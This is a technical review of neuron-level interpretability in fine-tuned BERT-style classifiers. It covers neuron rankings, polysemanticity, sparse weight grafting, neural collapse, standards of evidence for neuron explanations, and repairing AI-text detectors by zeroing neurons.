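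Some methods also agreed less with the others in BERT's last layer, which matters most for a classifier. Fan and colleagues scored each method by its overlap with a combined ranking from the others. From layer 6 to layer 12, the score for linguistic correlation analysis fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while the score for the probeless ranking fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. They suspect that neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, which would make it harder to select among them with a sparse probe. They did not test fine-tuned classifiers.

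Zeroing the neurons on different lists can also have very different effects on a model. On Emotions, Haider and colleagues zeroed the top 30% of neurons in fine-tuned GPT-2 under each of three rankings. Accuracy on the target class fell by 74 points with the ranking by activation size, 52 with the probeless ranking and 5 with the ranking by a probe's weights. They used activation size in their other experiments because it had the largest effect. But zeroing the largest activations also changes the layer most, so the comparison favours this ranking, much as Antverg and Belinkov's test favoured the probeless one.

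### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Researchers often name a neuron after reading the texts that activate it most, but the name can depend on which texts they use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in pre-trained BERT, using several collections of text. A neuron could appear to encode one simple concept in one collection and a different one in another. The same happened with directions that mix many neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't solve the problem.

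They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to how narrow each collection of texts is. To see the effect of narrow collections, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two signals, one for sport and one for the past tense. In news reports written almost entirely in the past tense, the texts that activate it most would all be about sport, while in a collection of sports writing they would all be in the past tense. Each reading would be correct for its own collection but would miss the other signal.

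In a fine-tuned classifier, a label given to a neuron based on film reviews may not fit how the neuron behaves on product reviews or tweets. A researcher can check by labelling the neuron again using different texts, including ones unlike the training data.

Shared words can create a similar confusion. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers, it looks polysemantic, but it may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this in nine pre-trained models, including the encoders BERT-base and ELECTRA. They compared feed-forward activations for pairs of sentences in four conditions, using 407 English words with at least two meanings:

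- the same word with the same meaning ($M_{\text{both}}$)
- the same word with different meanings ($M_{\text{word}}$)
- different words with the same meaning ($M_{\text{meaning}}$)
- different words with different meanings ($M_{\text{neither}}$)

Each $M$ is the average similarity of the activations in that condition. Their measure of how far the word itself outweighs its meaning is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

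A shared word produced more similar activations than a shared meaning did in all nine models. In BERT, $R$ fell unevenly from 0.66 in the first layer to 0.21 in the last. The effects of word and meaning were roughly additive, so the word's share of the total effect is about $(1+R)/2$. A shared word therefore accounts for about 83% of the extra similarity in BERT's first layer and about 60% in its last.

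This weakens the evidence for superposition based on counts of neurons that respond to several things. However, Ait Hou and Hwa's correction reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had marked as polysemantic.

The confusion could also affect comparisons between classes. AG News articles about business and about world politics may both contain "bank", so a neuron that responds to the word could be chosen for both classes. But Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the word itself in models without fine-tuning, and the effect may be weaker at the CLS token of a fine-tuned classifier.

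### Repeating the selection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a published list of neurons is unique. Gao and colleagues had claimed that a few feed-forward neurons in language models both predict and influence hallucinations, or answers not supported by the facts. Cavus and colleagues used two decoders, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They generated ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a probe with an $\ell_1$ penalty on all 348,160 feed-forward neurons.

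The probe selected between two and ten neurons, depending on the model and dataset. In Gemma, these predicted hallucination very well on biomedical questions, fairly well on general trivia and poorly on questions from web searches. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant effect. Cavus and colleagues report that zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not have this effect. The neurons therefore passed the two tests that such papers usually report.

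Tests of whether the list of selected neurons was unique gave weaker results. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had not selected. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the lists had an intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.69, which corresponds to sharing roughly 62% to 82% of their neurons. When they replaced the $\lambda_1$ penalty with a $\lambda_2$ penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed at the top of the ranking.

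The shared percentages are far above chance, since two random lists of ten neurons out of 348,160 would share 0.0003 neurons on average. But this overlap doesn't show that the selected neurons are the only ones that would work. If each had one equally good copy and the probe selected between them at random, two runs would still share half their neurons on average. The lists for trivia and biomedical questions had four neurons in common, also far more than chance, although no neuron was on the lists for all three datasets.

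A probe can consistently select the same neurons even if others carry the same information. In frozen BERT, for example, the neurons selected for AI-text detection were fairly stable under resampling, but a probe using the remaining neurons did almost as well without them.

Resampling the data for a probe leaves the model unchanged, but fine-tuning the same encoder again with a different random seed changes the order of the training texts and the starting weights of the classification head. With two labels and a single linear layer as the head, the first training step pushes the CLS vectors of the two classes apart along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{pos}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{neg}}$. This random initial direction differs between seeds, so the neurons that end up carrying the label could differ too.

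Rudman and colleagues found that some outlier dimensions recurred across four seeds and several tasks, which suggests that the choice of neurons is not entirely random. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained encoder start with the same coordinates, so it makes sense to compare their neurons one by one. But no one appears to have published a comparison of full neuron rankings across fine-tuning seeds for BERT or RoBERTa classifiers.

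Such a comparison would take little compute. A researcher could fine-tune the encoder with several seeds, list the top 30 of the last layer's 768 neurons for each copy, and count how many neurons each pair of lists shares. Two random lists would share 1.2 on average. Repeating the ranking for one copy on different texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the ranking method. If lists from the same copy shared 25 neurons and lists from different copies shared only 5, each list would describe one copy of the classifier rather than how BERT does the task in general.

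## Whether fine-tuning concentrates or spreads task information

Two copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task start from the same pre-trained encoder, so any difference in which neurons carry the label must arise during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can concentrate three separate things:

- The weight changes. It may change a few weights a lot or nearly all of them a little.
- The subspace of those changes. Even if every weight changes, the changes may combine only a few fixed patterns.
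- The activations. A few neurons or many may end up carrying the label.

A small change in weights can alter many activations. If fine-tuning changes one incoming weight of a feed-forward neuron in layer 3, any change in the neuron's activation shifts all 768 hidden dimensions, because the neuron adds to each of them, and affects every later layer. Conversely, changing all 3,072 weights that connect the feed-forward neurons of layer 12 to one hidden dimension would alter only that dimension, apart from the effect of the rescaling that follows.

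### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weight changes that preserves what fine-tuning achieved. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, mostly with prompts in which the model fills in a label word. Unlike prompt tuning, this changes the encoder's own weights. They then combined the pre-trained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

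$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The mask $\gamma$ has one entry per weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model uses the fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and the pre-trained value everywhere else. To find a good mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started with the 0.001% of weights that changed most during fine-tuning. They then let each mask entry vary between 0 and 1 and ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the mask to reduce the classification error, keeping the weights fixed.

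The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. The table shows accuracy in percent (for QQP, a score that balances the two kinds of error), with 4,096 training examples per label. The last two columns show results for other masks of the same size, one that selects weights at random and one that selects the weights to which the pre-trained model's predictions are most sensitive.

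| Task | Fine-tuned model | Learned graft | Random graft | Graft of sensitive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 80.3 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 65.1 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Panigrahi and colleagues report that the grafts, which use only one weight in 10,000, keep over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. But the pre-trained model can already do some of these tasks from the prompt alone. A random graft barely changes that model, so the random column approximates its accuracy before fine-tuning. Relative to that baseline, the learned grafts still recover the whole gain from fine-tuning on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP.

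The graft of sensitive weights also works on SST-2, recovering about 90% of the gain, although its mask and the learned graft's mask have only about 17% of their weights in common. Weight changes can therefore be redundant, as neurons can. On QNLI, the sensitive weights do much worse at this size but reach 81.3% with ten times as many weights.

A graft also doesn't correspond to a short list of neurons, since the 8,500 weights could be all the incoming weights of 11 feed-forward neurons or one weight in each of 8,500 neurons. For most tasks, they lie mainly in the middle layers. They belong mostly to layer normalisation, the incoming weights of feed-forward neurons, and the part of self-attention that determines what information passes between positions. On sentence-pair tasks, the grafted model also disagrees with the fine-tuned model on about 11% of texts.

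The result depends on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, and also found sparse grafts in classifiers with an ordinary linear head on the CLS vector. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam, no small graft performed well unless they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. This may be because Adam tends to move all weights by similar amounts. Since Adam is the usual choice for fine-tuning, many ordinary classifiers may have no sparse graft.

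In another experiment, they trained one RoBERTa on eight datasets at once and learned a separate mask for each. Even with AdamW, the masks stayed sparse and overlapped very little, perhaps because learning several tasks together makes the tasks less likely to share weights. The overlap was somewhat greater for similar tasks, such as MNLI and SNLI. Grafting one task's weights mostly helped that task and closely related ones.

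This specificity applies to weights, but activations can still overlap between tasks. Two tasks could change different incoming weights of the same feed-forward neuron, making that neuron important for both.

### A few directions for all the weights

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, asked how many independent patterns of change fine-tuning needs. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base in the ordinary way and saved the weights after every pass through the training data, 32 times for most tasks and 64 for MNLI. For each layer, they computed the main directions along which the saved weights lie. They then returned to the pre-trained model and trained it again, allowing the encoder to move only along those directions:

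$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathbf{V}\mathbf{t}$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the 7.1 million pre-trained weights of one layer, $\mathbf{V}$ holds the fixed directions, and $\mathbf{t}$ holds the 32 numbers that training can change. Changing $\mathbf{t}$ typically alters almost every weight in the layer, so the weight changes can be confined to a small subspace without being sparse.

The averages in the table cover eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes SST-2, QNLI and MNLI.

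| | Full fine-tuning | Encoder frozen | Random directions | Directions from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 82.1 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa, average | 85.4 | 57.0 | 71.1 | 84.4 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.8 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 |

On average, the 32 directions recover over 90% of what fine-tuning the encoder adds, but for BERT on SST-2 they recover only about a third. The figure of "32 numbers per layer" also excludes the embedding layer, which has more than 20 million weights, and the classification head. Zhang and colleagues trained both without the 32-direction restriction.

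The small number of directions is less informative than it looks, because the directions come from a full fine-tuning run on the same task. The straight line from the pre-trained weights to the fine-tuned ones is a single direction, and it would be enough to reach the fine-tuned model however complicated the changes were.

Random directions avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, can reach 90% of its full performance on MRPC with only 1,861 random directions. But full accuracy is 84%, so 90% of it is about 76%, and always giving the most common answer already scores 68%.

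Another subspace combined eight directions, one from a saved model for each task. With all eight, BERT averaged 82.5. Without the direction from the task being tested, the average fell to 76.5, compared with 70.8 for random directions. Tasks therefore share some useful directions, but performance on each also depends on its own direction.

Zhang and colleagues use "outlier dimensions" to mean individual weights that change unusually strongly during training in the subspace, not the outlier hidden dimensions that Rudman and colleagues studied. Zeroing outliers amounting to about 0.3% of the encoder's weights reduced BERT's accuracy to chance level, from 92.0% to 50.9% on SST-2 and from 83.4% to 33.6% on MNLI. Zeroing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

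Performance collapses on every task when the outlier weights are set to zero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these weights are crucial for task-specific knowledge. However, setting a weight to zero removes its pre-trained value as well as the change made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.90 to 0.92, setting it to zero is a change 46 times as large. Zhang and colleagues list the ten largest outliers in each of BERT's 12 layers, and 37 of these 120 weights are layer-normalisation scales, which make up only about 0.02% of a layer's weights. Setting a hidden dimension's scale to zero gives that dimension the same value for every text at that point in the network. The collapse could therefore be due to general damage to the encoder. Resetting the outliers to their pre-trained values, as in grafting, would better test whether they hold task knowledge.

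### Linguistic knowledge after fine-tuning

Experiments on activations give different results for each encoder. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks, then trained probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. As in their tests of pre-trained models, they ranked the neurons of all layers together and retrained the probe on the top 5% and the bottom 5%.

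The top neurons predicted parts of speech with at least 94.7% accuracy in every model, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of the bottom 5%.

| Fine-tuned on | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| MRPC | 94.6% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| MNLI | 93.9% | 84.8% | 41.1% |
| QNLI | 94.6% | 84.3% | 10.3% |
| SST-2 | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |

In BERT, fine-tuning hardly reduced redundancy. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it removed much of the information from the bottom neurons, and Durrani and colleagues conclude that linguistic information becomes more localised in these two models.

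Much of this change is a shift between layers. In BERT, probes on single layers found the linguistic information intact up to layer 9 for every task except MNLI. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to decline around layer 5, and accuracy in the upper layers fell by more than 35% and 70% respectively. The highest-ranked neurons also moved to lower layers. If the upper layers lose a property, their neurons will fill the bottom of a ranking that covers the whole network. A probe on the bottom 5% of neurons can then fail even if the property is as redundant as before within each lower layer.

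These probes also don't measure the task label. Durrani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reserves the upper layers for the task, which fits the earlier result that each of layers 8 to 12 in fine-tuned BERT can predict the SST-2 label. Fine-tuning can therefore make linguistic information less redundant and information about the label more redundant.

Durrani and colleagues also removed half the layers from each model. RoBERTa scored 92.0% on SST-2 without its top six layers and 83.7% without its bottom six, compared with 92.2% for the full model. BERT scored 90.3% without its top six layers and 88.1% without its bottom six, compared with 92.4% for the full model. RoBERTa can therefore perform this task almost as well without its upper layers, even though fine-tuning changes them most.

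### An argument from neural collapse

A result from image classification suggests that fine-tuning should spread the label over many neurons. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers for 300 to 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had stopped making errors on it. The last-layer vectors of each class clustered more and more tightly around their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from one another, and the head's weights came to point in the same directions as the averages. They call this neural collapse.

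With two labels, complete collapse would leave two points in the last layer, one for each label. These points would differ on almost every coordinate unless the line between them happened to line up with a few axes. Each coordinate on which they differ would predict the label perfectly. Papyan and colleagues did not test single neurons, so this is an inference.

The argument holds even if collapse is only partial. Suppose the two class averages in a 768-dimensional layer are 10 units apart in a random direction. The typical gap in one coordinate is then $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$. The table shows what happens as the texts of each class move closer together, assuming normally distributed activations and a threshold halfway between the averages.

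| Standard deviation within each class | Accuracy of a typical coordinate | Coordinates that reach 90% accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | none |
| 0.3 | 73% | about 25 |
| 0.1 | 96% | about 370 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | about 550 |

The classifier would also use many of these neurons. If the head's weights are proportional to the gaps $d_i$, as under neural collapse, each neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to $d_i^2$. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the effective number of neurons is then about $768/3 = 256$, and even the largest contribution is a little over 1% of the total. Replacing that neuron's activation with its average would almost never change the predicted label.

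This second conclusion depends on the direction of the line between the two class averages, which neural collapse does not determine. The pattern that Papyan and colleagues describe can be rotated freely, so the line could just as well run along a single axis. If outlier dimensions account for most of the difference between the averages in a fine-tuned encoder, the label could be concentrated in those dimensions despite the collapse. Dimensions that are outliers before fine-tuning tend to remain so, which makes a purely random direction unlikely.

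### Does neural collapse occur in fine-tuned encoders?

In the most direct test of neural collapse, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They estimated the spread within each class relative to the distances between class averages, and found no strong evidence of collapse on either dataset within the standard number of training passes. Longer training might still produce it.

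Networks normally fall short of complete collapse. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) points out that the last layers of real networks can't arbitrarily rearrange the vectors they receive. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree that begins before training errors disappear. A neuron could therefore become more predictive during fine-tuning even if the encoder never reaches complete collapse.

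Collapse on the training data doesn't guarantee that a label can be read from the vectors of new texts. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an image classifier whose training vectors collapse but whose test vectors don't. It also reports settings in which stronger collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance.

The results for fine-tuned BERT fit a partial version of the argument. Rudman and colleagues found many more outlier dimensions after fine-tuning, and several of them could predict the QNLI label. But a single neuron can predict the label well without neural collapse, because a large gap between the class averages has the same effect as a small spread within each class. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could measure the gap and the spread in all 768 dimensions before and after fine-tuning,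 on texts outside the training data. Counting the dimensions that predict the label well would show how widely fine-tuning spreads the label information.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) reports a loosely related result for decoders. Setting the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest average activations to zero in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 reduced performance on medical tasks by 20% on average. Versions fine-tuned for medicine or for following instructions withstood this better than their base models, especially in the Llama family.

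Greater robustness would be surprising if fine-tuning had concentrated medical knowledge in the most active neurons. However, setting strongly active neurons to zero can cause damage unrelated to the information they carry. Fine-tuning these decoders also taught them to answer in the required format, which is a broader change than learning to choose between a few labels.

### Changing how a network shares its neurons

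A training penalty can also influence how a network represents words. In *SAFR*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) trained a Transformer to classify film reviews with a penalty that discouraged the vectors of important words from overlapping with those of other words. A second penalty encouraged overlap between words that attend strongly to each other. They used a single-layer network with random word vectors, not a fine-tuned encoder.

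Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.0% on SST-2 but fell from 80.9% to 78.2% on IMDB. The rise on SST-2 may mean little, since deleting a random 30% of the words raised the ordinary network's accuracy there by 4 points.

Chang and colleagues scored interpretability by deleting the 30% of words with the highest "capacity", roughly the share of a word's representation that doesn't overlap with those of other words. They treated a larger drop in accuracy as better interpretability, because it means capacity identifies words the classifier needs.

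| Network | Drop on SST-2 | Drop on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | −3.2 points | 4.0 points |
| with a layer that masks unimportant words | 9.3 points | 14.4 points |
| with the masking layer and both penalties | 18.2 points | 27.0 points |

The masking layer alone accounts for a little over half of the improvement on SST-2 and a little under half on IMDB. The score also measures how well capacity ranks words, not whether individual neurons have clear meanings.

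SAFR's measures can't detect whether information is concentrated in a few neurons. They are based on dot products between word vectors, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. A network with one neuron per word would therefore get the same capacity scores as a rotated copy in which every neuron responds to every word. To concentrate information about a label in a few neurons, a penalty would have to depend on the neuron axes, as the $\lambda_1$ penalty on a probe's weights does.

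## When an explanation by one neuron or a small group can be trusted

Fine-tuning can leave information about a label concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many, so explaining a classifier by naming neurons requires evidence from that classifier. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim.

### Four claims and what would refute them

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that refutes it |
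|---|---|---|
| This neuron predicts the label | High accuracy on new texts, well above the best neuron in a network with random weights | Accuracy on new texts no better than in the random network |
| These neurons influence the output | Changing them shifts scores or flips labels more than changing similar random neurons does | Random neurons have as much effect |
| The classifier depends on these neurons | Accuracy falls a long way when averages replace all of them together | Accuracy hardly changes |
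| These neurons are the reason for this decision | Replacing them on this text changes the label, and replacing other sets of the same size doesn't | The label stays the same, or many other sets also change it |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims with a scheme from causal inference. Observations show correlations, such as one between a neuron's activation and the label. Interventions show how the model's output changes on average when someone changes the neuron. Counterfactuals concern what the model would have output for one particular text if the neuron had been different. Evidence of one kind doesn't establish a claim of the next kind. In the table, the first claim needs observations, the next two need interventions and the last needs a counterfactual.

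Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers. Readers could take roughly half of these claims as stronger than the evidence supports, though that share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal.

The order from weak to strong is approximate. A neuron can influence the output even if its activation doesn't predict the label, and it can determine the prediction for one borderline text while having little effect on overall accuracy.

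### A test procedure

1. State what counts as a neuron (hidden dimension or feed-forward neuron, which layer, which token position), which claim is at stake and which result would refute it.
2. Choose the neurons on one set of texts and measure everything on another.
3. Run the same search on copies of the network with random weights.
4. Compare the chosen neurons with random sets that match them in number and variance.
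5. Measure both how well the chosen neurons predict the label and how much accuracy the classifier loses without them. Remove them together as well as singly, since joint removal can do far more damage.
6. Repeat the tests for each class, on a second corpus and on a copy of the classifier fine-tuned with another random seed.
7. Report absolute effects beside ratios, with a margin of error.

Writing down in advance what result would refute an explanation makes it harder to call a tiny effect important afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, states what would count against a claim before presenting any results.

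Random weights provide a stricter baseline than 50% accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which parts of a dead salmon's brain appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the neuroscientists deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. The equivalent experiment for text ran 300 IMDB sentences through a BERT with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted the label better than expected from an untrained network.

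Among 768 neurons unrelated to the label, about 38 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and correcting for the number of tests removes these weak correlations. But even a network with random weights preserves some information about which words a text contains, so a probe trained on it can beat 50% accuracy for reasons other than chance. Comparing the fine-tuned network with randomly weighted copies takes little compute, since 20 copies are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just under 5%.

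Matching for variance matters because patching moves some neurons further than others. A hidden dimension with five times the average variance typically moves about 2.2 times as far as an average one. It could therefore flip more labels even if it were no better at distinguishing them.

Researchers disagree about how informative ratios to a random baseline are. Blicharz and Grunwald argue that the ratio to random sets is the informative figure in their patching test, because the probe reads 9,216 neurons and its prediction has to flip when fewer than 1% of them have changed. But a ratio can be large even when the absolute effect is small, as it was in that test. Similarly, when they compare the neurons selected for different language models, the average overlap is about 24 times what chance would produce, but two lists share only around 14% of their neurons.

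Leaving out a test never makes an explanation more certain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that asking fewer questions about a network leaves at least as many explanations that fit all the answers.

### An invented sentiment classifier

This example and its numbers are invented. A fine-tuned BERT-base labels film reviews as positive or negative, using a single linear layer on the CLS vector. It is 92.0% accurate on 10,000 reviews not used to train it or choose neurons. A researcher finds that hidden dimension 212 of the last layer predicts the label, and she claims that the classifier depends on it. She states in advance that a drop in accuracy of less than 5 percentage points would refute this claim.

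| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the neuron alone | 90.0% | 58% for the best neuron with random weights |
| Labels flipped by patching in its value from a text with the other label | 5% | 0.5% for single neurons of similar variance |
| Accuracy lost when its average replaces it | 0.2 points | 0.02 points for single neurons of similar variance |
| Accuracy lost when averages replace the 50 most predictive neurons | 0.5 points | 0.1 points for random sets of 50 with similar variance |
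| Accuracy of the neuron alone on product reviews | 84% | 88% for the whole classifier |
| Accuracy of the same neuron in a copy fine-tuned with another seed | 71% | 90% for the best neuron in that copy |

The neuron predicts the label of film reviews in this copy of the classifier, and that of product reviews somewhat less well. It influences the output slightly, but the classifier doesn't depend on it, since accuracy is still 91.8% without it and 91.5% without the 50 most predictive neurons.

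A paper could truthfully report that removing this neuron does ten times as much damage as removing a similar one, even though the damage is a net loss of 20 correct labels out of 10,000 reviews. If 55 correct labels become wrong and 35 wrong labels become correct, that loss is just large enough to be statistically significant. With only 1,000 reviews, the same rates would give a net loss of two, which could easily be due to chance.

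The researcher also checks positive and negative reviews separately and finds about the same loss on both, so the neuron isn't just pushing every review towards one label. This check would matter more with more than two classes, because a neuron can contribute to different classes in different ranges of its activation.

The explanation that can be trusted is that, in this copy of the classifier, hidden dimension 212 is one of many that predict the sentiment of a film review, and changing it alone changes few labels. This doesn't carry over to other copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task, where dimension 212 may predict sentiment much less accurately.

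### Explaining one decision and explaining the model

Replacing the invented neuron's value with the average changed the label for 90 of the 10,000 reviews, so the neuron did make a difference in those cases. This is a counterfactual claim about each review. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable in practice, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. The problem is smaller for the last layer of a classifier, where a researcher can rerun the same review and change only one neuron, although the result still depends on the replacement value.

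However, a neuron that made a difference need not be the reason for the decision. Suppose a review has a margin of 0.3 in favour of "positive", and the neuron's exact contribution is 0.5. Replacing its value with the average changes the margin to −0.2 and flips the label. If eleven other neurons each contribute more than 0.3, replacing any one of them would also flip the label. The review is a borderline case, so singling out one of the twelve neurons as the reason is arbitrary.

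When the classifier is more confident, there may be no decisive neuron. Suppose the margin is 2.5 and the average margin is zero. Forty neurons contribute 0.1 each, and all the others together contribute −1.5. Flipping the label requires replacing at least 26 of the 40 with their averages, and there are about 23 billion ways to choose 26. Leaving any 16 of the 40 at their actual values is enough to keep the label positive.

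*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, in which several causes would each be enough to produce the same result. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. A list of 16 particular neurons would look more precise but would hide the other explanations.

An explanation of the whole model has to hold across many texts. The neurons that determine the label of one borderline review may be irrelevant to the next, so combining explanations of single decisions doesn't produce a short list of neurons that the classifier depends on. Such a list would not explain every decision either, because even if removing ten neurons reduced accuracy to chance, some reviews would keep their labels.

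### Repairing a detector by removing neurons

A group of neurons can be useful without explaining anything. Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tried to repair classifiers that detect AI-written text but do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. They suspected that a few "confounding neurons" respond to the topic of a text instead of to whether a person or a model wrote it. In their main experiment, they looked for these neurons as follows:

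1. Fine-tune BERT-base on essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. Students wrote some of the essays and language models wrote the rest.
2. For each topic, pick five keywords that are frequent in its essays and rare elsewhere, such as "car".
3. Score all 36,864 feed-forward neurons at those words with integrated gradients, the kind of score that Dai and colleagues used to trace facts.
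4. Keep the neurons that score high on both human and AI essays, on the assumption that they track the topic and not the author.
5. Set up to 50 of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, without retraining the detector.

| Test texts | Accuracy after removal | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on other topics | 95% | 1.7 points |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | 83% | 6.9 points |
| XSum (news) | 89% | 3.0 points |
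| M4 (encyclopedia and academic texts) | 66% | 3.4 points |
| Ghostbuster (essays, news and creative writing) | 76% | 2.1 points |

Removing random neurons made almost no difference. When Borile and Abrate repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the gain averaged 5.2 points on HC3 and 4.0 on XSum, but varied a lot between seeds. When the detector was trained on HC3 instead, it gained 4.1 points on other HC3 topics but only 0.6 on the essays, and lost 0.2 on XSum.

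This is good evidence that the chosen neurons influence the detector, but weaker evidence for Borile and Abrate's hypothesis that the detector's problems originate in a small group of neurons. The repair closed only about a third of the gap between the detector's accuracy on HC3 and its accuracy of over 97% on texts like those it was trained on.

Fifty neurons were enough for a repair, but a very different list worked about as well. Borile and Abrate ranked neurons a second time by how well their activations at the keywords identify the topic. Removing 10,000 neurons chosen by this ranking, over a quarter of the total, raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the essays and 6.1 points on both HC3 and XSum.

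The information about authorship was redundant too. Borile and Abrate used the CLS token to find the 50 neurons most relevant to detection, almost all of which were in the last layers. Setting these neurons to zero lowered detection performance by only 1.0 to 1.7 points.

When neurons are set to zero to repair a detector, the gain has to hold on new texts without harming either label. It should also be larger than a simpler fix would achieve, such as changing the score above which the detector labels a text as AI-written. Setting neurons to zero may do much the same by shifting all the scores in one direction. For a repair, it doesn't matter whether the neurons are unique or what they represent.

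The results don't rule this out, because Borile and Abrate report only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each label. Their M4 collection has about 9,000 human and 53,000 AI texts, and Ghostbuster has 3,000 and 15,000. If the test samples have the same proportions, a detector that labelled everything as AI-written would score about 85% on M4 and 83% on Ghostbuster, higher than the repaired detector's scores.

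Removing neurons can also make the classifier less accurate. In one experiment, Borile and Abrate used an algorithm to find topics, some of which separated human from AI essays almost perfectly. Removing the neurons linked to those topics lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the essays, 5.2 on HC3 and 4.1 on XSum. Anyone using the method would need labelled texts from a new domain to check that it helps there.

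### When someone claims to have deleted a feature

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that a classifier no longer uses a text's topic because the developer deleted the neurons responsible. The developer could mean that the topic no longer affects the labels or that the network no longer contains information about it. Redundancy makes both claims doubtful, and each needs a separate test.

Borile and Abrate used a two-dimensional map of the detector's CLS vectors as evidence that their repair removes topic information. Texts on the same topic formed clusters before the repair, which set two neurons to zero, and the clusters merged afterwards. Borile and Abrate concluded that the detector could no longer separate the topics. But a two-dimensional map can hide differences that remain in the full 768-dimensional vectors, and they did not train a new probe to look for them.

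Their own scores suggest that almost half of the feed-forward neurons can tell the topics apart. This probably overstates how widely the network represents topics, because they measured activations at the keywords. A neuron that merely responds to the word "car" would identify essays about car-free cities. *What Would Falsify It?* similarly argues that information can be easy to read early in a language model because the relevant words are in the input. Even so, deleting 50 neurons leaves thousands of others from which a probe might recover the topic.

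The auditor can use pairs of texts that differ only in the feature to test whether it still affects the labels. If changing the topic flipped 8% of the labels before the deletion and 7% after it, the deletion achieved little. The developer's own measure can be misleading. For example, when Voria and colleagues removed stereotype neurons, this affected how BERT filled in missing words but hardly changed the classifiers' accuracy.

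To test whether the information is gone, the auditor has to train a new probe on the edited network, since the developer's old probe may fail only because it relied on the deleted neurons. If the new probe succeeds but the paired texts always get the same label, the information is probably still there but unused. That may be acceptable if the classifier's weights will never change. But if the developer fine-tunes the classifier again, training could put the information back to use, so the auditor should repeat the paired test afterwards.
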